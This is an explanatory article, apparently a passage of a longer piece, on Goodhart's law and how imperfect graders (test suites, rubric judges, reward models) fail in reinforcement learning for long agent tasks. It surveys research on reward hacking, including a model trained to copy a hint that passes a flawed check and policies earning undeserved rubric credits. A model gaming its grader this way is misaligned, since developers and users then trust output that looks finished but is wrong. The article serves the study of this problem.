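# Goodhart's Law and Imperfect Graders in Long AI Agent Tasks

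## How long agent tasks are graded, and what is in dispute

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s, but it applies well outside economics. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, they will close many calls, but some customers will have to ring again because their problems weren't solved. The law matters for artificial intelligence because developers train AI models by scoring their outputs and reinforcing whatever scores well, which makes the score a target.

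The score for a short output, such as the answer to a maths problem, can be close to exact. But developers increasingly train AI agents on much larger jobs. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a terminal, files or a browser, and its output may be a whole program or a research report. People cannot read thousands of such outputs in full, so tests or other AI models score them. Researchers disagree about whether these scores are good enough to train agents for work that would take a person weeks or months.

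### From instruction to grade to model update

In an invented example, a company gives an agent three weeks to build a database engine, the software that stores records and answers queries about them. The instruction lists the queries the engine must handle, sets a speed target, and requires that no saved record be lost if the power fails. The agent plans the work, writes code, runs it, fixes what breaks, and stops after three weeks with perhaps 60,000 lines of code in a few hundred files. The complete attempt, from the instruction to the final output, is called an episode.

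A grader then scores the output. A grader is anything that scores outputs in training or selection, and many papers use the term "verifier" instead. Here the grader might be a suite of 2,000 tests that each load some records, run a query and compare the result with the expected one. If 1,960 tests pass, the grade is 0.98.

Reinforcement learning then uses the grade to change the model. Chris Barber and JS Denain describe the process in a 2026 essay for the research institute Epoch AI, which draws on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and an update to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) makes the successful strategies more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. Some common algorithms compare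 several attempts at the same task, so if every attempt gets the same grade, the attempts don't improve the policy. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. On the database task, 64 attempts of three weeks each would take more than three and a half years of agent time.

At no point in this procedure does anybody show the policy a correct engine. Whatever it learns about quality, it learns from the grade.

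If none of the 2,000 tests cuts the power halfway through a write, an engine that holds new records in memory and copies them to disk only during a normal shutdown will pass. It will also beat a properly built engine on the speed tests, because memory is faster than disk. This engine is an accepted error, an output that passes the grader but fails the intended task. Reinforcement learning makes such engines more common because they score well. The result is reward hacking, in which the grade rises while performance on the intended task falls or does not rise with it. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for models that converge on unintended solutions with a high reward. None of this has to be deliberate, since attempts that skip the disk by chance still get better grades.

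*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea in symbols, where x is the instruction and y is the output. The true objective r\*(x, y) is what the developer wants. Nobody can observe it directly, so training uses a proxy r̃(x, y). The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. In the database case, r̃ ranks the memory-only engine above the durable one, which is the reverse of the ranking under r\*. The gap between the two objectives is Δ = r\* − r̃, and reward hacking is a shift of probability towards outputs with a high r̃ and a worse r\*. According to Wang and colleagues, a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs that the data behind the grader hardly covered, and for those outputs a high proxy reward is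 no longer a reliable sign of quality.

Optimization pressure is how strongly training or search selects outputs for their grade. It can act without any training, as in best-of-n, where a developer samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest grade. In training, researchers often gauge its effect by the KL divergence, which is how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point, measured in nats. Many training methods penalize this distance by subtracting from the grade.

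The false-accept rate, the probability that the grader passes a given wrong output, is easy to confuse with the hacked share, the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong. If a policy produces 100 engines, of which 20 work and 80 do not, and the grader passes all 20 working engines and 4 of the broken ones, the false-accept rate is 4 in 80, or 5%, and the hacked share is 4 in 24, or about 17%. A developer can't work out either number from the grades alone. Estimating them requires a held-out test, which the agent never sees and nobody optimizes against, or an audit, a costly independent check of whether an accepted output is correct.

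### The graders in use

For programming tasks, developers widely regard a test suite as the most reliable grader. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team, which builds the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, produces such suites in bulk. It takes a bug fix and its accompanying tests from a public code repository, and requires that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Such a suite checks the final code, not how the agent produced it, and covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Some suites don't test the stated task at all. The Qwen team found tests of unrelated functions and tests whose expected output contained a typo. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, METR (2025), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, often found that working code needed more work before anyone could use it.

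Where tests can't cover the work, developers use learned graders, which are trained models. One kind is a language model that marks the output against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes rubrics as specialized judges, one for each prompt, that replace older reward models. For web pages, the Qwen team used checklists averaging 25.9 items on function, content and appearance, among other things, and gave the judge the source code and screenshots. A screenshot shows a page in a single state, so the judge can miss a menu that fails to open. For the database engine, the same method would use a few dozen criteria and a judge that reads as much of the 60,000 lines as fits in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

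A reward model gives a single number without using a checklist. Developers ask people many thousands of times which of two responses is better, and train the model to predict their choices. Wang and colleagues point out that this compresses many separate qualities into one score, and that the score reflects whatever tended to win approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. People comparing two 60,000-line engines would probably rely on little more than first impressions.

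The Qwen team uses another agent to grade long programming jobs. The grader receives the code and the specification, turns the specification into a checklist of requirements, checks each one, and reports the share that pass and an overall score. The team uses an agent because full coverage of a large program can take hundreds of tests, and every implementation has odd cases that no prewritten test suite covers. The agent can write tests for the specific program it is grading. But its coverage depends on which parts of the program it inspects, and early versions of the grader often read the code without running it.

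Finally, the people who asked for the work can grade it. Users seldom give scores, but they do reply "no, revert it", rephrase the request, or move on to the next one. The Qwen team regards users as the most faithful graders because every other grader only approximates what users intended. However, about three quarters of the reactions in the team's records from engineers at its own company carried no clear verdict. Users also judge only what they run into, so the memory-only engine would satisfy them until the power failed.

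*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks graders by how far one can trust a pass. Programs that check formal mathematical proofs rank highest, since they do not accept a wrong proof. Executable tests and physical measurements rank below them, and human judgment and the opinion of another model are near the bottom. A long output usually needs several of these graders. Tests can determine whether the database engine returns the right rows, but its readability and its fitness for next year's features are matters of opinion.

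The Qwen team evaluates graders on three criteria. A grader is scalable if it is cheap enough to run as often as training requires. It is faithful to the extent that its grades reflect what the user really wants. It is robust if its judgments hold up on varied and adversarial outputs, even as the policy being trained keeps getting stronger. The team thinks most graders meet two of the three criteria. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful, but a policy can exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert human review is faithful and robust but far too slow and expensive to use at scale.

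### Four replies to the missing signal

Long tasks pose a problem for reinforcement learning even when the policy doesn't exploit its grader. The policy has to finish a whole episode to get a grade, and a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information. Toby Ord (2025), in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, notes that the first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 already wrote about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) per competition maths problem, and a May 2025 release wrote about 23,000. He quotes the writer Steve Newman, who says that training on month-long projects would yield one bit of learning per month. A month's work is also difficult to check, so long tasks seem to offer very little to learn from. According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the gap between easily checked and hard-to-check work, some researchers conclude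 from this that an AI that could serve as a research intern must be further away than the engineering feats of current models suggest.

One answer is that checking is easier than producing. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, and any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

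- people agree on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of a check tracks real quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked by degree, beyond pass and fail.

Wei adds that developers can make checking easier by writing an answer key or a thorough test suite in advance. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly wrote in a 2025 blog post that verifiability is the most predictive feature of what the new methods can learn. Wei does not claim that checking a task is always easier than doing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years, far longer than proposing one.

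In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had agents build a test suite and then improve their program against it for as long as it took. On two projects that he estimated would take people 3 to 30 years, the agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, with low code quality and various bugs and missing features. He tentatively concluded that, for software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, the length at which public models succeed half the time is somewhere between a month and several years of human work. He says easy checking helps because developers can train on such tasks and agents can catch their own mistakes as they work. He kept the two projects private, so outsiders have only his estimate. He also reports that the same models show much weaker judgment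 on less clearly specified work.

The Qwen team thinks that, for coding agents, checking whether a program does what the user wanted is becoming harder than writing it. Current models easily generate complex programs, but users leave much of their intention unstated and often cannot state it until a faulty result shows them what they left out. The team proposes improving graders along with the agents. It describes a cycle in which a new grader guides the policy well for a time, the policy outgrows it and starts to exploit it, and developers then rebuild the grader. The team reports that one such updated monitor sharply reduced exploitation in bug-fixing tasks.

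Others would split long work into parts that are short enough to check. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that subgoals made training more stable on puzzles and web navigation, and that agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Greenblatt's essay argues that his tasks go well in large part because they are easy to break up and delegate, and that one should expect less from work that would be hard to hand to a huge team of people who each know little of the whole.

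Another hope is that real-world use will eventually reveal what works. If a database loses records, customers will complain and leave, and their complaints can serve as training data. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Their argument is about continual learning, but it also applies to grading, since a test suite is a small simulation of the conditions a program will meet.

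### The objection

Critics accept that graders supply a signal, and even that agents improve on it for a while. Their objection consists of three claims about what happens as training continues.

The first is that training exploits whatever flaws the grader has. Any grader that is practical to run thousands of times only approximates what the developer wants, and reinforcement learning favours any change that raises the grade, whether it makes an engine better or only makes it look better. The Qwen team calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective, and does not think developers can eliminate it with patches. In Barber and Denain's interviews, people who build training tasks consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality in a task, even though models had become better at avoiding reward hacking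 over the previous year.

Anyone can write a program that halts, but no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. In ordinary life this hardly matters, because a customer who receives a baffling program can refuse it and ask for a clearer one. But heavy optimization searches for outputs that get high grades, so it finds the cases where the checker is wrong. For example, a layperson grading a photo-sharing site can see that it loads but can't tell whether it leaks passwords.

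The second claim is that longer outputs make the problem worse. A program of 60,000 lines has far more places for a fault than one of 600, and faults can also arise between parts that each work alone. Graders can't increase their effort to match, so they properly check a smaller share of the output. Correct results also become rarer as tasks get harder, so more of the top grades can go to work that took shortcuts. Training would then produce work that scores well and looks finished but is wrong, most often on the long tasks where people most need a reliable grader.

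The third claim is that the four replies fail for this same reason, because each needs a sound grader somewhere. If checking is easy only for outputs that nobody has optimized against the check, training removes the asymmetry. Better graders may fail too, since Wang and colleagues warn that policies and graders that develop together often end up with the same blind spots. Splitting the work into parts requires a grader for each part and another for how the parts fit together. In the real world, people penalize only the faults they notice. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), an essay on why researchers disagree about AI risk, makes this case with household goods. It argues that almost any object in a house is worse than it need be in ways its buyer never noticed, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. By the same reasoning, customers would prefer the memory-only database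 engine for its speed until a power failure lost their data, and an engine that corrupted one record in a million might keep its good reputation for years.

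## How training raises the grade while correctness falls

Training against a flawed grader can make the work worse, even though the grader still passes correct work. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows when this happens for a grader that gives only a pass or a fail and stays the same throughout training. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on grades from an automatic check such as a test suite.

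### Acceptance, hacked share and correctness

Every output is either correct, an accepted error (such as the memory-only database engine) or rejected. Moya and colleagues assume that the grader never rejects a correct output, so any fall in correctness must come from rewarding wrong outputs.

The policy's acceptance, p, is the probability that the grader passes an output, and q is the hacked share of the outputs that pass. The probability of a correct output is therefore p(1 − q), and the probability of an accepted error is pq. The average grade is p regardless of q, so two policies with the same acceptance get the same grade even if all of one policy's passing engines work and none of the other's do.

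Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the acceptance rate from 0.40 to 0.90 while the hacked share of accepted engines rises from 0.25 to 0.80. Correctness starts at 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 and ends at 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The developer sees the pass rate more than double, but the policy produces working engines less often than before training. If the acceptance rate and the hacked share both rise at a steady pace, correctness first climbs to about 0.32 and then declines.

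| Point in training | Acceptance p | Hacked share q | Correct outputs | Accepted errors | Rejected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 28% of the way | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| End | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

The turning point follows from the formula for correctness. At any moment, correctness changes at the rate

(1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt.

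The first term is the gain from having more outputs pass. The second is the loss as passing outputs shift from correct ones to accepted errors. Correctness falls whenever the loss is larger, that is, when

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

Moya and colleagues prove (Proposition 3.1) that the grade rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if this inequality holds at some moment. One direction of the proof uses the fact that exact training on the grade never lowers it, so if correctness is falling, acceptance must be rising.

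Correctness can rise even as the hacked share grows. If acceptance went from 0.40 to 0.90 while the hacked share rose from 0.25 to 0.40, correctness would go up from 0.30 to 0.54. The policy would be better at the task, but 40% of the engines that passed would be broken, compared with 25% before.

### What makes the hacked share grow

The grader gives the same reward for a correct output and an accepted error, so the reward does not directly favor either. The preference comes from the policy, because all outputs depend on the same weights and an update that makes one output more likely also changes the probability of many others. Some updates that raise acceptance happen to increase the probability of accepted errors more than that of correct outputs.

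To make this precise, Moya and colleagues define a direction for each group of outputs. The direction s_G is the change to the weights that raises the log-probability of correct outputs fastest, and s_H and s_N are the same for accepted errors and rejected outputs. They then track z, the logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct outputs, which rises and falls with the hacked share. Under exact training on the grade,

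dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

The hacked share grows if and only if the sum in the square brackets is positive (Proposition 3.2). The two terms in the sum are the two forces behind reward hacking in this model.

The term q‖s_H − s_G‖² is called "hack bias" and is never negative. It is large when accepted errors are common, and when changing the weights can make them more likely without also making correct outputs more likely. Training reinforces whatever passes, so if a quarter of the passing engines keep their records in memory, a quarter of the reinforcement goes to that design.

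The other term, (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N), is "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when correct outputs differ from rejected ones in broadly the same way that accepted errors differ from correct ones. Suppose the failing engines mostly fail because they are too slow. Working engines are then faster than failing ones, and memory-only engines are faster still, so learning to be fast favours the memory-only design and the leakage is positive. If the failing engines fail because they handle records carelessly, learning to take care favours durable engines and the leakage is negative. Negative leakage works against hack bias and can outweigh it.

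Hack bias can compound because a larger hacked share directs more of the reinforcement to accepted errors, which enlarges the share further. The policy generates its own training examples, so nothing outside it restores the balance. But this result describes only one moment of training. The directions s_G, s_H and s_N shift as the weights change, and the sum can switch sign. The factor p(1 − p) also shrinks as acceptance approaches 1, so the hacked share changes ever more slowly. If every output passes, training on the grade stops and leaves the accepted errors in place.

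The simplest case is a policy with three possible outputs, one from each group, and a separate weight for each. Here the hacked share grows only if accepted errors are already more common than correct outputs, so a policy that started with a hacked share of 0.25, as in the invented example, would become more reliable with training. For its hacked share to rise to 0.80, something else would have to favour the accepted errors, such as a shortcut that resembles good work but takes less effort.

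Moya and colleagues tested the predictions in a simulation where the policy chooses among 48 fixed responses to each of eight prompts. Acceptance always started at two thirds. When the hacked share started at 0.1, acceptance and correctness both improved throughout the run. At 0.3, correctness improved and then declined. At 0.5, it declined from the start. The leakage started at −1 and the hack bias at four times the hacked share, so they balanced at a starting share of 0.25. Replacing the simple policy with a small neural network produced the same three patterns.

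They also kept the starting hacked share at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness rose briefly and then fell when leakage was positive, but rose throughout when leakage was strongly negative. So whether training against a grader does harm depends on what the policy has to learn to pass, as well as on how often the grader is wrong.

### A language model that learned to copy the hint

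The formulas describe idealized training, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. To test whether the same thing happens in ordinary training, Moya and colleagues built a task for Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, followed by six digits to convert. The answer has twelve digits, but the grader checks only the last two. Each prompt also includes a twelve-digit answer as a hint, with the correct last two digits and at least one mistake before them, so a model that copies the hint passes with a wrong answer.

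Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct solutions and then added examples that copy the hint. In the run they call N40, the final fine-tuning examples were 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the grader rejects. They then trained the model for 20 rounds with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt. Each round used two prompts with eight answers each, for a total of 320 answers over the 20 rounds. They did not penalize KL divergence.

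On prompts the model had not trained on, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The hacked share rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. These figures are averages over five runs with different random seeds, all of which moved in the same direction. In a check with a different mixture, N20 (40% correct solutions, 40% copied hints and 20% rejected answers), acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. When the researchers also audited a sample of the accepted answers and trained on the results, correctness rose. They prove that, in general, it is impossible to tell from the training record alone which accepted outputs are wrong.

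The starting point was highly artificial. The researchers taught the model to copy, put something to copy in every prompt, and used a grader that checks exactly the part of the hint that is correct. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong when reinforcement learning began. In real training, the policy would have to discover the shortcut itself, and correct outputs might be far more common at first. N20 doesn't show how much the starting mixture matters, because its hacked share also began above one half and its different examples changed what the model had learned. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred graded answers can turn an existing bad habit into nearly the only behaviour, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

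### Earlier curves of true quality against optimization

Four years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported a similar rise and fall with learned graders that give a score instead of a pass or fail. Plotting true quality throughout training takes a very large number of human judgments, so the researchers instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" grader to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the results. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

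The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted the gain in gold score, R, against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the curves:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

The number α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization pulls it back down. Both depend on the proxy grader.

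For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 samples. The gain would fall to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples. Best-of-n is therefore a fairly gentle form of optimization. For reinforcement learning, the formula gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Training can reach that distance because each update starts from the result of the previous one.

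The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and its predictions held when they tested it on up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues connect the two parameters to different versions of Goodhart's law. If the proxy is just the true score plus random noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise, so true quality improves less than the proxy score does. When noise and true quality vary equally, for instance, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real. But with well-behaved noise, true quality never falls. The researchers therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a grader might learn from ordinary answers that longer is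 better, and keep rewarding length after the extra text stops helping.

Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores and weakened the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers warned that a policy able to deliberately manipulate its grader might not follow these curves. The experiment also does not capture any difference between the gold grader and what people want.

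### Why quality can rise before it falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation that applies to problems with a finite number of situations and actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which that reward increases.

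The solid is like a fenced field where the true reward increases to the north and the proxy increases to the east-north-east. A walker who follows the proxy from the middle of the field also moves north, so both rewards improve until the walker reaches a fence that runs south-east. Following the fence still raises the proxy because it leads further east, but it also leads south, so the true reward falls. In general, the true reward is sure to improve at first if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart and the policy starts inside the solid. Each time the policy reaches a new face, the true reward may start to fall, but this is less likely when the proxy is close to the true reward.

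The researchers ran 30,400 trials in small simulated worlds such as grids, trees and random networks of states, using proxies at varying distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the trials, the true reward dropped from an earlier high. In the rest, none of the weaker levels of optimization they tried gave a higher true reward. The percentage depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it can't serve as an estimate for language models, but it is evidence that optimizing a flawed reward doesn't always end badly. The researchers also derived a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the drop if one knows roughly how far the proxy can be from the true reward.

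The pattern also appears without a separate grader. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy directly on human preferences between pairs of responses. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4's judgments of the summaries in place of a gold score. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Many of the runs allowed to move furthest peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

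Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the evidence for a hump is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately while the largest held up better, so the finding that policy size makes little difference may not apply to these methods.

### What a limit on KL divergence can do

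In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the usual penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the training early would have done. The researchers caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

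The analysis by Moya and colleagues helps explain this. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it is the same for a move towards correct outputs as for an equal move towards accepted errors. The probability of accepted errors can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. At 0.02 nats, that is 10 percentage points. At 2 nats or more, the limit rules nothing out, because it allows a change of 100 points. Picking the best of 1,000 samples already takes the policy to about 6 nats.

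Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data behind the grader. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and K is the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

While K is small, the limit on movement restricts the gain, which reproduces the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the grader provides no more information, and further optimization risks harm with no prospect of gain. The theory assumes that the true scores of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve. It sets an upper limit on the gain but does not predict how steeply quality falls afterwards.

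In the reanalysis, the amount of optimization at which the peak occurs depends on the amount of comparison data and grows very slowly with it. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. People can compare short answers by the thousand, but comparing two programs that each took weeks to write would take far more work. This suggests that graders for such programs would have little data and could support only light optimization, though nobody has tested this.

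The experiments used a gold grader with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. Log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, while √M explained only 80.3%. The advantage of √log M over log M was clearer for the larger proxies. The slow growth is therefore well supported within this set-up, and the exact formula somewhat less so. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model. They did not train a policy or use human preferences, so the rule remains untested for reinforcement learning on real feedback.

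### When a flawed grader is still worth using

All of these curves rise at first, so a developer who stops during the rise ends up with a better model than at the start. Stopping at half the distance to the peak yields 75% of the greatest possible gain under the best-of-n formula and about 85% under the formula for reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so half the distance corresponds to about half the steps. But the grade keeps rising after the peak, so only a held-out test or other outside evidence can show where the peak is.

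Correctness may not always peak and then fall during training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models graders that pass some wrong outputs and fail some correct ones. J is the probability that the grader passes a correct output minus the probability that it passes a wrong one. Wrong outputs gradually die out if J is positive, with grading errors mainly slowing the process, but they take over if J is negative. A test suite that passes 95% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.65, so in this model training against it would still lead to correct programs. In experiments on programming tasks with artificially added grading errors, the outcome switched when J crossed zero, as predicted.

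This is consistent with the copied-hint experiment, despite appearances, because the effect of training depends on which wrong answers pass. The grader in that experiment rejected many wrong answers, so on average it passed correct answers more often than wrong ones. But it passed every copied hint, just as it passed every correct answer, so the policy was free to drift towards whichever was easier to produce. It is therefore much safer to optimize against a grader that occasionally errs on every kind of answer than against one that always passes some kind of wrong answer that is easy to produce.

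Test suites in real use have both kinds of flaw. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers fixed their predictions and analysis in advance. They trained models against test suites that were already weak, not deliberately sabotaged. On average, training did not increase the share of wrongly accepted programs. The share drifted down in one of three groups of runs and stayed flat in the other two, even when the researchers trained for twice as long.

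This is the most direct evidence against the claim that training always enlarges a grader's flaws. It also fits the theory, since the suites were too lenient but still rewarded correct programs more overall. But the averages hid the fact that close to half of the reward the suites gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs. These cases were concentrated in certain tasks, and the researchers could predict which ones from the tests alone.

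Optimizing against a flawed grader is thus a reasonable bet when the policy can reach correct outputs more easily than errors the grader accepts, and a bad bet when a reliable shortcut is easier. In the database example, training on the 2,000 tests might greatly improve how the engine sorts and filters records, because writing correct code is probably the simplest way to pass. The same tests could make the engine worse at saving records, because skipping the write to disk is easier and faster.

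## Which grading errors are exploited, and what the outputs look like

Training does the most harm when a kind of wrong output is easy to produce and reliably passes the grader. When a language model grades answers against a rubric, that output is often a long, well-organized answer that mentions the right things but gets some of them wrong. Earlier work found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. Rubrics make the process easier to trace because the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion.

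### How a judge's mistakes enter the reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed these verdicts through training. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models. In their set-up each question has its own rubric, and each criterion k has a weight w_k. A judge reads the answer and sets g_k to 1 if the criterion holds and to 0 if it doesn't. Positive weights mark things the answer should contain, and negative weights mark faults. The reward is

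R = [ Σ_(w_k > 0) w_k g_k + Σ_(w_k < 0) |w_k| (1 − g_k) ] / Σ |w_k|.

Suppose a patient asks about blood-pressure drugs. A hypothetical rubric gives 5 points for naming a suitable drug and its dose, 3 for listing at least three side effects, and 2 for advising a check-up. It also has a −2 criterion for suggesting a drug that clashes with the patient's other medicine, scored as 2 points for avoiding one. An answer that lists only two side effects but is otherwise right earns (5 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.75. If the judge wrongly accepts the short list, the same answer earns 1.00, and training reinforces it as if it were perfect.

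The researchers trained the main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (7 billion parameters), on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, with answers of up to 2,000 tokens. They ran each subject twice and changed only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheap model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the trained policy's answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the judge's grades and the panel's came from the judging. The policy never trained on the panel's verdicts.

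On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel on 92.1% of verdicts in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. Even with 82.9% agreement, more than a third of the credits the weak judge gave in medicine were wrong before training started. By the panel's count, the untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical rubric. The weak judge wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its verdicts and wrongly refused one in 6.8%, so out of 100 criteria it gave roughly 18 deserved credits and 10 undeserved ones.

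The panel can be wrong too. The researchers compared all the models' grades with those of medical and science experts, using a measure that weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. Panel members scored between 79 and 81. The strong judge did as well, at about 80, and the weak judge was only a few points behind, at 76 in medicine and 75 in science. However, the experts had marked answers from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained to satisfy these judges.

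### What the policy learned from each judge

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy's answers every 25 training steps and identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative because a single dissenting panel member removes a case from the count. They cover only the new credits in each interval, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of everything the policy had learned was worthless.

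The policy learned a good deal from the weak judge. The panel's grade for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 while the weak judge's own grade kept rising. The score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, also rose and then fell. It started at 0.214, peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and dropped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge as the grader in training, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and barely declined. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with reward models, and here a better judge postponed or prevented the fall.

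Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher grades from the panel, but their exploitation rates under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The researchers also found a way to detect the peak without a better judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the same answers became when they removed the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. It followed the panel's grade closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best value fell within 100 steps of the panel's. The weak judge's grade gave no sign that training should stop before the end.

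The method relies on the policy already being able to follow the rubric when shown it. Here, even the untrained model could meet most of the rubric's criteria when it saw them. It scored 0.75 in medicine, about twice the highest score reached by training the model against the weak judge without showing it the rubric.

### Three ways to earn an undeserved credit

Across the four runs, the training judges gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the structure of each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of mistake accounted for nearly all of these credits, in similar proportions.

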